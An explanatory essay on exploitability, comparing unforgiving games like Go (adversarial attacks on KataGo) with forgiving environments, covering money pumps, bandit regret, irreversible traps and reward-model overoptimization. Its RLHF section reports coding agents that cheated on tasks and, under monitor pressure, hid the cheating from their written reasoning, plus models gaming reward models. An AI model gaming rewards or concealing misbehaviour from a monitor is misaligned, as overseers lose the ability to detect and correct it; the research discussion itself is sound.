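# Does exploitability matter outside zero-sum games? Unforgiving games and forgiving environments

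## What makes Go unforgiving and other environments forgiving

In game theory, exploitability measures how much worse a fixed strategy does against the opponent best suited to beat it than an unbeatable strategy would do. It is used for zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is the other's loss, and researchers grade programs that play games such as poker and Go by it. Many AI systems now work outside such games as agents, programs that take a series of actions on their own, such as editing software or running errands on the web. An agent can have a weakness as bad as any game program's and still lose little by it if its environment lets it notice and repair the mistake.

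Go is unforgiving even for KataGo, a program stronger than any human professional. In *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, Gleave, McLean and colleagues (2023) trained an opponent that gets KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones and then slowly surrounds the ring. KataGo rates the ring as nearly indestructible until it is too late to save it, so it loses the stones and the game.

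Unlike a Go player who makes a bad move, a coding agent that ruins a file can usually undo the damage, because programmers keep their files under version control, which stores earlier versions. The manual for Git, a widely used version control system, shows how to recover a mistakenly deleted file with one short command. Coding agents use the same commands, both to recover from accidents and to run experiments that a Go player can't try during a game. Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, analysed about 154,000 runs by coding agents. In one of them, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro fixed a bug correctly, then restored the old file to see how the code behaved without the fix. The experiment exposed a second bug in the same file, and the agent finished with both repaired.

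### The rules of Go

In Go, two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the intersections of a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Stones don't move once placed, but the opponent can capture them. The British Go Association's *How to Play* explains capture in terms of liberties, the empty points directly next to a stone along the lines. Stones of the same colour that are next to each other along the lines form a string and share their liberties. When the opponent fills a string's last liberty, the whole string comes off the board, however large it is.

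Some groups are alive, meaning they can never be captured. A player may not make a move that leaves their own stone without liberties, unless the move captures something. So a group that encloses two separate empty spaces, called eyes, is alive, because the attacker would have to fill both and the rules forbid filling the first. A group that cannot make two eyes and is cut off by living enemy stones is normally dead. Its owner cannot save it by adding stones, and the opponent removes it as prisoners at the end of the game.

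Each side scores one point for every empty intersection it has surrounded and one for every prisoner. A captured stone is therefore worth about two points, one as a prisoner and one for the intersection it leaves empty. Forty dead stones are worth roughly eighty points to the other side, while White's bonus for moving second is about seven. Tournaments often set that bonus at 7.5 so that no game can end in a draw. The larger total wins, and a loss by half a point counts the same as a loss by eighty.

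### Measuring a weakness

Rock-paper-scissors is small enough to show the definitions in full. A win scores +1, a tie 0 and a loss −1. The game is zero-sum because the two players' scores in any round add up to zero. When paper beats rock, for example, one player gets +1 and the other gets −1.

A best response is the strategy that does best against one fixed strategy. Against a player who always throws rock, the best response is to always throw paper. This is also the simplest adversarial policy, meaning a strategy fitted to make one particular opponent fail. Such a policy may be hopeless against anyone else. For example, "always paper" loses every round to "always scissors".

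*Anticipatory Fictitious Play* (2022) gives exploitability its usual exact form. Write the game as a table *A*, with a row for each move of the first player, a column for each move of the second, and the first player's score in each cell. A strategy *x* is a list of probabilities, one for each row. The value of the game, *v\**, is the average score the first player gets when both sides play optimally; in rock-paper-scissors it is zero. Then

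exploitability of *x* = *v\** − min(*x*ᵀ*A*),

where the second term is the average score of *x* against whichever reply hurts it most. "Always rock" scores −1 against paper, so its exploitability is 0 − (−1) = 1, the highest this game allows. A player who throws rock half the time and the other two a quarter each loses to "always paper" in half the rounds and beats it in a quarter, which makes an exploitability of 1/4. Throwing all three equally often brings the figure to zero.

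A player's average-case performance is its result over the situations it normally meets, and its worst-case performance is its result in the situation that is worst for it. Suppose your usual opponents in rock-paper-scissors throw scissors four times in five and paper otherwise. Always playing rock then earns 0.6 a round on average, though its worst case is still −1. Playing perfectly at random averages zero against every opponent, so low exploitability doesn't guarantee good results against the opponents you normally meet.

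Researchers measure both quantities with pools of simple programs. Lanctot and colleagues (2023), in *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors as a Benchmark for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, scored a player by its average return against a randomly drawn program and by its loss to the most damaging program. *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026), which uses the same scores, points out that a player can beat most of the pool and still be very exploitable by one member. When Lanctot and colleagues trained a new exploiter against each program, the most damaging opponent already in the pool inflicted, on average, only 75.2% of the loss that the new exploiter could. Testing a player only against existing opponents will therefore tend to miss some of the losses that an opponent trained to exploit it could inflict.

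Go programs have the same gap between average and worst-case play, but it is larger. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) describes average play far beyond human ability and worst-case failures that humans would easily avoid. Newly trained opponents kept beating KataGo even after its developers had trained it against the known attack.

The definition works less well outside zero-sum games, for two reasons. First, the value *v\** is a single number only because the game is zero-sum. Other games can have several stable outcomes with different payoffs, and then "unbeatable play" no longer gives one score to compare with. Second, and more important here, an opponent in a zero-sum game who only wants to do well will choose whatever is worst for you, because your loss is their gain. In other games, the opponent's best choice may not be the worst one for you.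 A seller haggling with a shopping agent would like a higher price, but gains nothing if the agent crashes halfway through the order.

### What Go takes away

A hidden weakness is so damaging in Go partly because the payoff is zero-sum. Other features of the setting also contribute, and each has a milder form that may or may not be present in another environment.

| In a game of Go | What may replace it elsewhere |
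|---|---|
| One decisive result for the whole game | Bounded stakes: a mistake costs a limited amount |
| An opponent who searches for the weakness | Indifferent surroundings, which do not aim at it |
| No leaving: to resign is to lose | Withdrawal: the agent can drop a task at modest cost |
| No outside help during play | A mentor: a person or system the agent can ask |
| No taking back moves | Undo: the agent can restore the earlier state |
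| One player whose every move stands | Redundancy: a backup, a test or a second reviewer can catch the error |

Go is unforgiving largely because an opponent can search for an agent's weaknesses. Gleave and colleagues note that the ring positions rarely occur in games between humans, so KataGo could have gone on winning for years without meeting one. Their trained opponent produced them on demand. A compiler or a file system may often trip an agent up by accident, but it doesn't use the agent's past failures to cause new ones.

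Reversibility is a property of single actions, though people often attribute it to a whole line of work ("code is reversible"). *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three requirements for exact restoration: someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, the agent must already be able to write that state back without another person's help, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the change in the meantime. An email fails the third requirement as soon as it arrives, even if the sender deletes it afterwards. Restoring can also do damage. In the paper's tests, putting back a saved copy of a whole file erased work that somebody else had added since.

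Builders can deliberately make an environment more forgiving by letting users undo an agent's actions, but this may work for some actions and not others in the same session. Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, describes automatic snapshots that let the user rewind file edits made with the agent's editing tools. The snapshots do not cover files the agent changes through shell commands, and they usually miss edits by helper agents working under it. To undo changes the snapshots miss, the user needs Git or some other backup. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) describes a system that logs file changes for the same purpose.

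The chance to undo a mistake also helps only agents that take it. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 1,794 runs by coding agents on command-line tasks. Of the successful runs, 71% had recovered from at least one error, which is good evidence that mistakes in this environment are often survivable. In half of the failed runs, the agent had made its decisive error by step 7 and, by about step 12, had passed the point after which it never recovered, though the files may well have been repairable throughout. The first visible sign of trouble typically came only around step 16. In a clearer example from Gupta and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash wrote a correct fix with its first edit, replaced it with a wrong one, and never went back.

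KataGo's trouble with the ring is partly of this kind too. Being able to take back its last move would hardly help, because it made the bad decisions many moves before its evaluation drops. It would need to take back more moves or detect the danger earlier.

### The properties come apart

The properties in the table occur in different combinations, so environments don't divide neatly into zero-sum, dangerous ones and cooperative, safe ones.

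A purely zero-sum game can still be forgiving. In rock-paper-scissors played for a penny a round, "always rock" is as exploitable as a strategy can be, but a player who notices after ten rounds that the opponent is exploiting it has lost ten pence and can switch strategies or stop playing. Go also becomes much more forgiving when two friends agree to let each other take back blunders, even though it remains zero-sum.

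An environment can be unforgiving even without an opponent. Suppose an agent tidying a disk deletes the only copy of ten years of records. Nobody gains from the loss, but the agent has entered a trap, a state that permanently rules out good outcomes. A backup would have made the mistake recoverable.

Many environments are unforgiving in some ways and forgiving in others. An agent that reads web pages may encounter text that an attacker planted to mislead it, so it faces an opponent much as a Go player does, but most of its actions are easy to reverse. The seriousness of the danger depends on which actions the attacker can make it take.

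### Adding up the loss

A simple product keeps these properties apart:

expected loss = *p* × *f* × *U*

Here *p* is the chance that the agent meets its weak spot during a task, *f* is the chance that it then fails, and *U* is the part of the resulting loss that nobody can recover, including the resources spent on repair. For an agent with several separate weak spots, the total is roughly the sum of *pfU* for each one.

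As a hypothetical example, suppose ordinary opponents reach a ring position by accident once in 10,000 games, and the program then loses nine times in ten. The weakness makes it lose one extra game in about 11,000, and no normal tournament would reveal it. An opponent who can steer every game into such a position raises *p* to 1 without changing *f*, *U* or the program's skill, and the program now loses nine games in ten.

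Suppose a coding agent meets a weak spot in one task out of twenty, fails there half the time, and wrecks eight hours of work with each failure. Without recovery, the average loss is twelve minutes per task. If version control restores the work in five minutes, the average loss falls to seven and a half seconds. The agent still fails just as often, so the whole reduction comes from *U*.

Average-case performance depends on the value *p* takes in ordinary use, while exploitability measures the loss when a hostile opponent sets *p*. A forgiving environment reduces the last factor instead, so a high exploitability score can occur alongside small actual losses, and the score alone is not enough to predict how large those losses will be.

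The product is an average, so it is a poor guide when *U* includes a trap, because an agent may not get enough further tries for a rare catastrophe to average out. The three factors also don't always vary independently. An attacker who can choose among several weak spots has reason to prefer one where *U* is large, such as tricking the agent into sending a private file to a stranger, which even a complete version history can't undo.

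## Theory of exploitation: whether a weakness costs anything when nobody is looking for it

An opponent makes a weakness more harmful mainly by raising *p*, the chance that the agent ends up in a situation that exposes the weakness. When nobody is looking for the weakness, *p* depends on ordinary events and on how developers train the agent, and it may be close to zero. Philosophers have debated a simple, precisely defined version of this, in which the weakness lies in the agent's preferences.

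### A money pump

Suppose an agent prefers bananas to apples, carrots to bananas, and apples to carrots. These circular preferences break transitivity, the rule that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023), the philosopher Adam Bales describes such an agent paying a penny for each swap.

The agent starts with an apple and £1. It pays a penny to swap the apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to swap the carrot for an apple. This leaves it with an apple and 97p. After 33 such rounds it has an apple and one penny, which it pays to swap the apple for a banana. This series of trades is called a money pump.

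The agent might like variety. As Bales points out, it could value a banana now, a carrot next and an apple after that, in which case it got what it paid for. The example shows a loss only if the agent cares about which item it ends up with and how much money it has left.

"Exploitable" has a narrower meaning in this debate than in research on games. It describes an agent whose preferences would lead it to accept a series of trades that guarantees a loss.

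Money pumps entered discussions of AI through an argument about what very capable systems will be like. On this argument, developers will work hard to make such systems competent, and an agent that pays for a series of trades that leaves it where it started is not competent. Advanced systems would therefore not be exploitable, and so would act as if they maximised expected utility, the average value of an action's possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Bales rejects several steps of this argument, including the one relevant here, the assumption that competent agents will avoid being exploitable.

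### Why immunity may not be worth its price

Bales argues that immunity to hypothetical exploitation has no benefit. Someone can run a money pump only if they know the agent's preferences, want to take advantage of them and are able to make the trades. For example, an agent might have circular preferences about a rare mineral, but only someone with access to the mineral could profit from them.

Even an exploiter who could run a money pump may not need one. Fraudsters use false information, skilled investors profit from people who understand the market less well, and states threaten each other with force. Consistent preferences protect against none of these, so if an agent removes its circular preferences, a determined exploiter may just switch to another method.

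Immunity to exploitation also has drawbacks. The effort of making an agent's preferences consistent could instead go into teaching it about financial markets, which might save it more money. Checking every choice against every other takes an enormous amount of computation once the agent distinguishes many possible states of the world. Bales doesn't treat this as decisive, because an agent can use a coarser picture of the world or settle for approximate consistency, but both options have drawbacks too.

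Inconsistent preferences can also do harm when an AI system helps to train its successor. Suppose the system prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. To make the successor consistent, it must remove one of these preferences. If it removes the preference for C over A, the successor may give up resources to get A instead of C, which the original system considers a worse outcome.

Companies and democracies seem to manage with the same defect. Suppose three board members rank three plans as follows:

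| Board member | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Z | X | Y |
| Bob | X | Y | Z |
| Carol | Y | Z | X |

Each member's preferences are consistent, but the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, each by two votes to one. Successive governments can produce a similar cycle over several elections. Bales infers that either the resulting losses are small or voting has advantages that outweigh them, though he presents this only as suggestive evidence.

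It is fairly weak evidence, because a board's environment protects it in ways that its voting rule does not. Members remember last month's vote and would object to paying for the same change again. The board can also lose without paying for repeated changes. A chair who wants plan X can first hold a vote between Y and Z, which Y wins, and then a vote between Y and X, which X wins. The chair can get any of the three plans adopted by changing the order of the votes. The chair knows the members' rankings, has a reason to use them and controls the agenda, so all of Bales's conditions hold.

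Software may also meet those conditions more easily than a board does. Bales mentions that an adversary with access to an AI system's source code might find new ways to exploit it. When thousands of customers run the same program, an attacker who finds one weakness can use it against all of them. The team that beat KataGo didn't need access to its internal workings, only the ability to see which moves it would play.

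Bales concludes that pressure to be competent will push AI systems towards consistent preferences, most strongly in situations that they meet often and that carry a serious risk of exploitation, but that it will probably leave some inconsistencies where nobody is likely to find them.

### Losses that need no exploiter

An inconsistent agent can lose without anybody taking advantage of it. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Yudkowsky (2017) borrows an example from AI researcher Steve Omohundro. Someone prefers Berkeley to San Francisco, San Jose to Berkeley, and San Francisco to San Jose, and so keeps taking taxis from one to the next. The drivers charge ordinary fares and need not know the passenger's preferences. Even if the rides were free, the passenger would lose time that nobody else gained.

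In another of Yudkowsky's examples, Alice starts with eight apples and one orange. She trades the eight apples for two oranges, then one orange for two apples, and then another orange for three apples. She ends with five apples and one orange, three fewer apples than she started with. She could have made each trade with a different person who simply wanted some fruit.

The same thing can happen without any trading. Yudkowsky imagines a hospital administrator who wants to save as many lives as possible with a fixed budget. A liver transplant costs $1,000,000 and saves one life, while a dialysis machine costs $100,000 and saves three. If the administrator pays for the transplant and turns down the machine, the hospital spends $900,000 more and saves two fewer lives than if it had done the reverse. This happens without anyone exploiting the hospital or benefiting from its mistake.

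Bales anticipates this reply in a footnote. He accepts that outside events can lead an agent through a losing series of choices. But because such events won't expose every inconsistency, he argues that they justify only a limited immunity, which is likely to develop naturally. Only the threat of adversaries could justify removing every weakness, because only an adversary could target whichever one an agent has.

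The fruit example shows how much targeting matters. Suppose a trader offers the agent one of the three fruits at random each day, for a penny. On one day in three, on average, the offer is the fruit the agent prefers to the one it holds, and the agent pays. It loses an average of a third of a penny a day, compared with a penny a day if the trader always makes the right offer. If the trader instead picks at random from a hundred goods, and the agent ignores all but the three fruits, the average loss falls to a hundredth of a penny a day. A trader who knows the agent's preferences can still take a penny a day, or a dollar a day by making a hundred offers.

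This supports Bales's view of the value of complete immunity. If an agent often loses in the same way, its developers also have a reason and an opportunity to correct it.

Bales's answer works less well for rare events with high stakes. The hospital administrator might face the choice between the transplant and the machine only once, too rarely for anyone to learn from the result, and the two lives are still lost. The absence of an exploiter makes *p* smaller but doesn't limit *U*. So Bales has a good argument against making sacrifices for full immunity, but it doesn't show that the remaining weaknesses do little harm.

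### Learning against chance and against an adversary

Bales's argument depends on protection requiring some sacrifice, and learning theory can quantify that sacrifice in a simple setting. In the bandit problem, named after slot machines ("one-armed bandits"), a learner repeatedly chooses among several options and sees only the result of the one it chose. Its regret is the total it loses compared with always choosing the single best option.

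If each option's results are random with a fixed average, regret can grow as slowly as the logarithm of the number of rounds, *T*. Suppose the worse of two options loses an extra Δ per round on average. The learner needs to try it roughly (ln *T*)/Δ² times to be confident that it is worse, and each try adds Δ to the regret, so the total is roughly (ln *T*)/Δ. Doubling the number of rounds adds only a small fixed amount.

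An adversary who sets the results can make regret grow with the square root of the number of rounds, *T*, even against a good learner. Ignoring constant factors, regret after a million rounds is then about 1,000, compared with about 14 when it grows logarithmically. Average regret per round still shrinks towards zero in both cases, because √*T* and log *T* both grow more slowly than *T*.

A predictable learner does much worse against an adversary. Suppose it always picks whichever of two options a fixed rule ranks higher. Each round, an adversary who knows the rule assigns a loss of 1 to the option the learner is about to pick and 0 to the other. After 10,000 rounds the learner has lost 10,000. The two options' losses add up to 10,000, so one of them has lost at most 5,000, and the learner's regret is at least 5,000. The learner can protect itself by choosing partly at random, as a player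 does in rock-paper-scissors.

Regret can be of order √*T* even without an adversary. If two options differ by only 0.01 on average, 10,000 noisy results may barely be enough to tell them apart, and choosing the worse one every time gives a regret of 100, which is √10,000. The logarithmic rate applies when the difference stays fixed as the number of rounds grows. An adversary can always present the learner with options this close, which might not happen by chance.

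A learner does not have to know in advance whether its results will come from chance or from an adversary. *Tsallis-INF* (2018) introduced a single algorithm that achieves the best possible order of regret in both cases, and also when results come mostly from chance but an adversary corrupts some of them. This last case resembles the situation of many deployed agents, whose surroundings are mostly indifferent but occasionally hostile.

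The algorithm works by choosing at random with changing probabilities. In the version given in the textbook *Online Learning* (2019), with losses between 0 and 1, it chooses the probabilities *x*ᵢ in round *t* that minimise

Σ *x*ᵢ *L*ᵢ − 4√*t* Σ √*x*ᵢ,

where *L*ᵢ is the estimated total loss of option *i* so far. The first sum favours options with small past losses, and the second keeps some probability on all of them. If one option is worse by Δ per round, its estimated loss falls behind by about Δ*t*, and solving the minimisation gives it a probability of about 4/(Δ²*t*). Each such choice costs Δ, so the expected cost in round *t* is about 4/(Δ*t*). Adding this up over *T* rounds gives roughly (4/Δ) ln *T*, the slow growth that is possible against chance. If an adversary keeps the two options' losses close together, the probabilities stay close together too, and the adversary can't predict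 the next choice.

The textbook proves that, with two options, this algorithm's regret is at most 32√*T* against an adversary. Against chance, it is also at most 256(1 + ln *T*)/Δ, measured against the option with the lowest average loss. For Δ = 0.2, going from a million rounds to a hundred million raises the first limit from 32,000 to 320,000, but the second only from about 19,000 to 25,000. Because the constants are large, the second limit at this Δ becomes the lower of the two only after about 300,000 rounds.

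So in this problem, worst-case protection doesn't make regret grow any faster when nobody is attacking. This depends on careful design, though. The algorithm belongs to a family with one adjustable parameter, and *Tsallis-INF* shows that only the value 1/2 gives the best rates both with and without an attacker under the same settings. The problem is also forgiving, because each loss is bounded, the learner sees the result at once, and no choice removes an option from later rounds.

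Protection has reduced ordinary performance more in image recognition, where an attacker can make a program misread a picture by changing it too slightly for people to notice. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the AI safety research nonprofit FAR.AI, collects some of the evidence. DensePure was the leading method in 2022 among those with a mathematical guarantee against small changes, and it classified 84% of unaltered pictures correctly. Unprotected programs had reached that level four years earlier, and the best of them had since reached 91%. On a collection of celebrity faces, another defence reduced accuracy on unaltered pictures from 99.43% to 94%, about ten times as many errors.

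Whether such a defence is worth having depends on how common attacks are. Suppose an attack always fools the unprotected program and fools the protected one half the time, and every error does the same harm. With the accuracy figures for faces, the defence reduces total errors only if attackers have altered more than about one picture in ten. If errors under attack do much more harm than other errors, as they might at a border crossing, the defence is worth having even when attacks are much rarer.

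### When training does the searching

An agent with no outside opponent may still face a search for weaknesses, because training is itself a search. Developers often train a language model with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of the model's answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which answers they prefer. The developers then train the main model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. These scores substitute for human judgments and are sometimes wrong.

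Optimising for the judge's score will tend to find those mistakes. Suppose one answer in a thousand is gibberish that the judge wrongly gives 10 points, and the judge correctly gives every other answer 8 or less. Someone who reads one answer at random will almost never see the problem. A system that generates 100 answers and keeps the highest-scoring one outputs gibberish about 10% of the time. This rises to 63% with 1,000 answers and over 99% with 5,000. Selection has raised *p* almost to 1 without making the judge any worse, much as the trained opponent does in Go.

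A weakness can be exploited without anyone intending it. FAR.AI notes that the "adversary" may be a fairly simple optimisation process, such as the standard method for adjusting a neural network's weights. Reward models for language have given high scores to gibberish, so developers penalise the language model trained on those scores for moving too far from its original behaviour. Human judges can make similar mistakes. In one case, a robot trained on human judgements learned to look as if it was grasping an object when it wasn't.

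Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect. They used a large reward model in place of human raters and treated its scores as the truth. They then trained smaller reward models to imitate it and optimised a language model against those. The smaller models' scores kept rising, but the true score rose at first and then fell. When the system generated many answers and kept the best-scoring one, the true score closely followed the formula

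gain in true score = *d*(α − β*d*),

where *d* measures how far selection has moved the answers from the original model's behaviour, and α and β are constants fitted to the data. The gain is greatest at *d* = α/(2β). At twice that distance it has disappeared, and further optimisation makes the answers worse than they were at the start.

A similar pattern appeared with a newer kind of judge, a language model. Baker, Huizinga, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, trained coding agents that sometimes cheated on their tasks. The monitor model read the agents' written reasoning, and the agents earned less reward when it found signs of cheating. A little training against this monitor made the agents both more capable and better behaved. With too much, they still cheated at a significant rate but no longer revealed it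 in their reasoning.

Many plans for making advanced AI safe use "helper" models to train or check a main system. FAR.AI considers a weakness in a helper more dangerous than one in the main system, because training will push the main system to exploit any helper whose score it is rewarded for. FAR.AI rates the risk as high for training on a reward model and lower for imitating human examples, where the main system has no score to inflate. It also rates the risk as lower for tools that only inspect a finished system, but the risk rises if developers keep changing the system until it passes.

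### Danger, or a need for more feedback?

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, disagreed in the comments on *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*. He argued that in ordinary RLHF, people can keep rating new answers as training goes on. If the main model finds an error in the judge, the faulty answers appear among those being rated, people mark them down, and the judge improves. The judge only has to be right about the kind of answers the main model currently produces. A judge with more weaknesses therefore needs more human feedback, but the process still works.

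Greenblatt also expected such failures to be mostly harmless, because a model that has learned to fool its judge produces worse answers, and its developers notice early and have commercial reasons to fix it. He thought RLHF already used feedback efficiently enough and was improving as models grew.

Adam Gleave, FAR.AI's co-founder and one of the researchers who attacked KataGo, accepted this reasoning up to a point. He agreed that remaining flaws in the judge don't matter once training has led the main model to good behaviour, because the main model is the final product. But he thought developers might need far more extra feedback than they could collect. The number of ratings might grow exponentially if people had to correct most of the judge's errors one by one, but only linearly if the judge generalised well from its corrections. He expected the problem to be harder when developers want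 a model to exceed the best humans at a task, because the model then has to learn something new, which takes much more training than bringing out an ability it already has.

Gleave worried most that temporary mistakes might have lasting effects. If training rewards bad behaviour for a while before anyone notices, later correction might remove the behaviour, or it might teach the model to hide it better. He suggested that whenever people find that the main model has fooled the judge, they restore it to an earlier saved version and retrain it with a corrected judge. This would use more feedback but would avoid building on the bad behaviour.

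He later moved closer to Greenblatt on ordinary RLHF. At worst, he wrote, the model would keep jumping from one of the judge's errors to the next, which would make it useless but probably not very dangerous. He still worried about tasks too complex for people to judge, where they can't supply the correction.

Much of the disagreement is about how forgiving training is. Greenblatt's argument works well if people can recognise a bad answer and developers can collect enough ratings before the damage builds up. The experiment by Baker and colleagues only partly supports Gleave's worry that penalties can teach a model to hide bad behaviour, because people didn't correct the monitor during training. In Greenblatt's account, they would.

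### How much exploitation is tolerable

FAR.AI counts the problem of robustness as solved if AI systems "cannot be practically exploited to cause catastrophic outcomes", so a system need not be unbeatable. A system would meet this standard even if an attacker could permanently trick it into handing over 10% more resources in a trade. It would also meet the standard if an attacker could divert most of its resources for a while, provided that this had no permanent bad effects and that attackers eventually ran out of such tricks.

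One of FAR.AI's examples is a self-driving car that earns 1 point for reaching its destination and loses 10 for crashing. Because of a flaw, it earns 3 points for circling the block when it sees certain stickers on road signs. Someone who puts up the stickers can reliably make the car fail, so its worst-case performance in the ordinary sense is poor. But the passenger only arrives late, and the car passes FAR.AI's test.

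But an agent can't always afford a permanent loss of 10%. A trading agent that normally buys at £100 and sells at £130 still makes £20 if suppliers trick it into paying £110. If it normally sells at £105, the same trick makes it lose £5 on every trade, and it will eventually run out of money unless it stops trading. Whether a weakness is tolerable therefore depends on how often the loss recurs and whether the agent can leave, as well as on the size of each loss.

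Even this lenient standard seemed hard to meet in 2023. FAR.AI estimated a 20% chance of meeting it before transformative AI (AI with effects on the scale of the industrial revolution), a 45% chance of meeting it afterwards, and a 35% chance of never meeting it.

FAR.AI nevertheless thought that a main system with good aims would not necessarily be dangerous just because others could exploit it, especially if it could find and repair its own weaknesses. It worried most that a main system might exploit its helpers during training and end up with bad aims. It also worried that an exploitable system, even one with good aims, might be unable to stop hostile people or other AI systems.

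One commenter objected that the definition depends on the difference between "cannot be exploited" and "will not be exploited". If nobody tries to attack a system, it may be safe in practice without being any more robust. Bales would see little reason to add protection in that case. But this safety lasts only until somebody starts looking for a weakness, as happened with KataGo.

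## Theory of mistakes that cannot be undone: limited stakes, withdrawal and asking for help

In the bandit problem, a learner that picks the wrong option can pick another in the next round. Some mistakes remove that chance. A robot that falls down a stairwell can't try a different route to the door, whether it was pushed or fell by accident. Learning theory studies such cases with a model in which actions have lasting effects.

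The model is called a Markov decision process. At each step, an agent sees its current state, meaning the situation it is in, and chooses an action. It then receives a reward and moves to the next state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. For a delivery robot, the state might be its position and battery charge, the actions might be moves in four directions, and the reward might be 1 for each parcel delivered. A bandit is the special case with a single state, so the agent's actions never change its later options.

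### Heaven or Hell

Suppose an agent starts in front of two doors. One leads to a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step forever, and the other to a state that gives a reward of 0 forever. The agent cannot return from either state and has no information about which door is which. In *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, Leike (2016) credits this example to the AI researcher Marcus Hutter.

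An agent that always takes the left door has no regret if heaven is on the left. If heaven is on the right, its regret after *m* steps is *m*. If the agent tosses a coin, its expected regret is *m*/2 in both cases. So whatever the agent does, its regret grows in proportion to time in at least one of the two worlds. After one step it learns which door leads to heaven, but it can no longer use the information.

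This failure can happen without an adversary. Choosing at random protects a bandit learner against an opponent who predicts its choices, but here it only spreads the risk between the two worlds. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. An untried action might lead to paradise or to disaster, so the agent takes a serious risk whether it tries the action or ignores it.

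### How most guarantees avoid the problem

Most proofs that an agent's regret grows slowly assume that the agent can recover from any mistake. Some assume that the environment returns the agent to its starting point after each episode, as a video game does. Others assume that the process is "communicating", meaning that the agent can get from every state to every other. *The regret lower bound for communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2025) makes this second assumption.

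In a communicating process, the known guarantees get weaker as the way back gets longer. Leike cites a limit on regret of roughly

*dS*√(*At*),

where *S* is the number of states, *A* the number of actions and *t* the number of steps. The diameter, *d*, is the number of steps an agent needs on average to get from one state to any other. Doubling the diameter doubles the limit. A trap makes the diameter infinite, and the guarantee disappears.

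A less obvious way to avoid the problem is to measure regret only from the agent's present state. Plaut and colleagues point out that an agent in hell counts as successful by this measure, because every action there earns 0 and it has no better choice. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) notes that algorithms designed to do well by this measure in sufficiently general environments eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they keep trying actions at random.

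Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved a stronger result in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. They showed that, under an assumption about the true environment, an agent guaranteed to approach optimal behaviour in every computable environment ends up "destroyed" or "incapacitated" with probability 1. To meet that guarantee, the agent has to keep exploring forever, and in a dangerous place the risks add up. If each experiment has a one in 1,000 chance of being fatal, the chance of surviving 10,000 of them is about one in 22,000.

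The usual assumptions are reasonable in some settings, such as when a coding agent works on a disposable copy of a project and can start again from a clean copy after any mistake. They stop being reasonable when the agent can also send emails, because it cannot undo sending them.

### When an agent can recover

Leike gives a precise condition for an environment in which mistakes don't matter in the long run. Let *V*\*ₜ be the average reward per step that the best strategy could still earn from step *t* onwards, with near rewards counting for more than distant ones. The environment is recoverable if

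max over π of | E[*V*\*ₜ after acting optimally] − E[*V*\*ₜ after following π] | → 0 as *t* → ∞,

where E means the expected value and π can be any strategy, however bad. (Strictly, the maximum is a supremum, the smallest number that none of the differences exceeds.) In words, an agent that has behaved as badly as possible until step *t*, and then switches to the best strategy, can expect to do almost as well from then on as one that behaved well from the start.

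Suppose a robot that gets lost in a building can always get back to work within ten minutes. If it plans 100 minutes ahead and counts each minute equally, being lost reduces the value it could still obtain by at most 10%. If it plans 10,000 minutes ahead, the loss is at most 0.1%. If it enters hell, it loses 100% however far ahead it plans. So the condition depends partly on the agent's planning horizon, which has to grow over time. With a fixed horizon of 100 minutes, the loss could stay at 10%, and even this harmless building would fail the condition.

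Leike proves that in a recoverable environment, an agent whose behaviour approaches the optimum has regret that grows more slowly than time. The horizon must also grow more slowly than time, or the agent might spend a constant share of its time exploring. Thompson sampling is one method that qualifies. The agent picks a hypothesis about the world at random, favouring more probable ones, and acts on it for a while before picking again.

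Recoverability concerns what the best strategy could do after a mistake, so it doesn't guarantee that a particular agent will recover.

### Copying an expert

The value of recovery is easier to calculate for programs that learn by imitation. Developers record an expert doing a task, such as driving, and train a program to choose the same action as the expert in each recorded situation. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that small errors can compound. After one mistake, the program may be in a situation the expert never encountered, where its training gives it little guidance and it makes more mistakes.

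Suppose the program departs from the expert's choice with an average probability of *e* per step, the task lasts *T* steps, and each step costs between 0 and 1. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give two limits on how much more the program's run can cost than the expert's:

- If the program may be unable to correct its errors, the extra cost is at most *eT*².
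- If recovering from any error costs at most *m*, the extra cost is at most *meT*.

With an error rate of 0.001 per step, a task of 100 steps and a recovery cost of 5, the expected cost per run is at most 10 if errors cannot be undone and at most 0.5 if they can. The cost can reach 10 if all the risk falls on the first step. A 10% chance of error there averages 0.1% per step over the run, and an error spoils all 100 steps. If the risk is spread evenly, an irreparable error spoils about half the run on average, and the expected cost is about 5. With recovery, the program makes 0.1 errors per run on average, each costing at most 5, which gives the limit of 0.5.

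The gap widens as the task gets longer. Over 1,000 steps, the first limit is 1,000, equivalent to losing the entire run, while the second is 5.

The recovery cost *m* is the most that any single wrong action, in any state, can add to the total cost if the expert controls the rest of the task. The comparison is with a run from the same state in which the expert chooses every action. If some action leads into a trap, *m* can be as large as *T*, and the second limit is then no better than the first.

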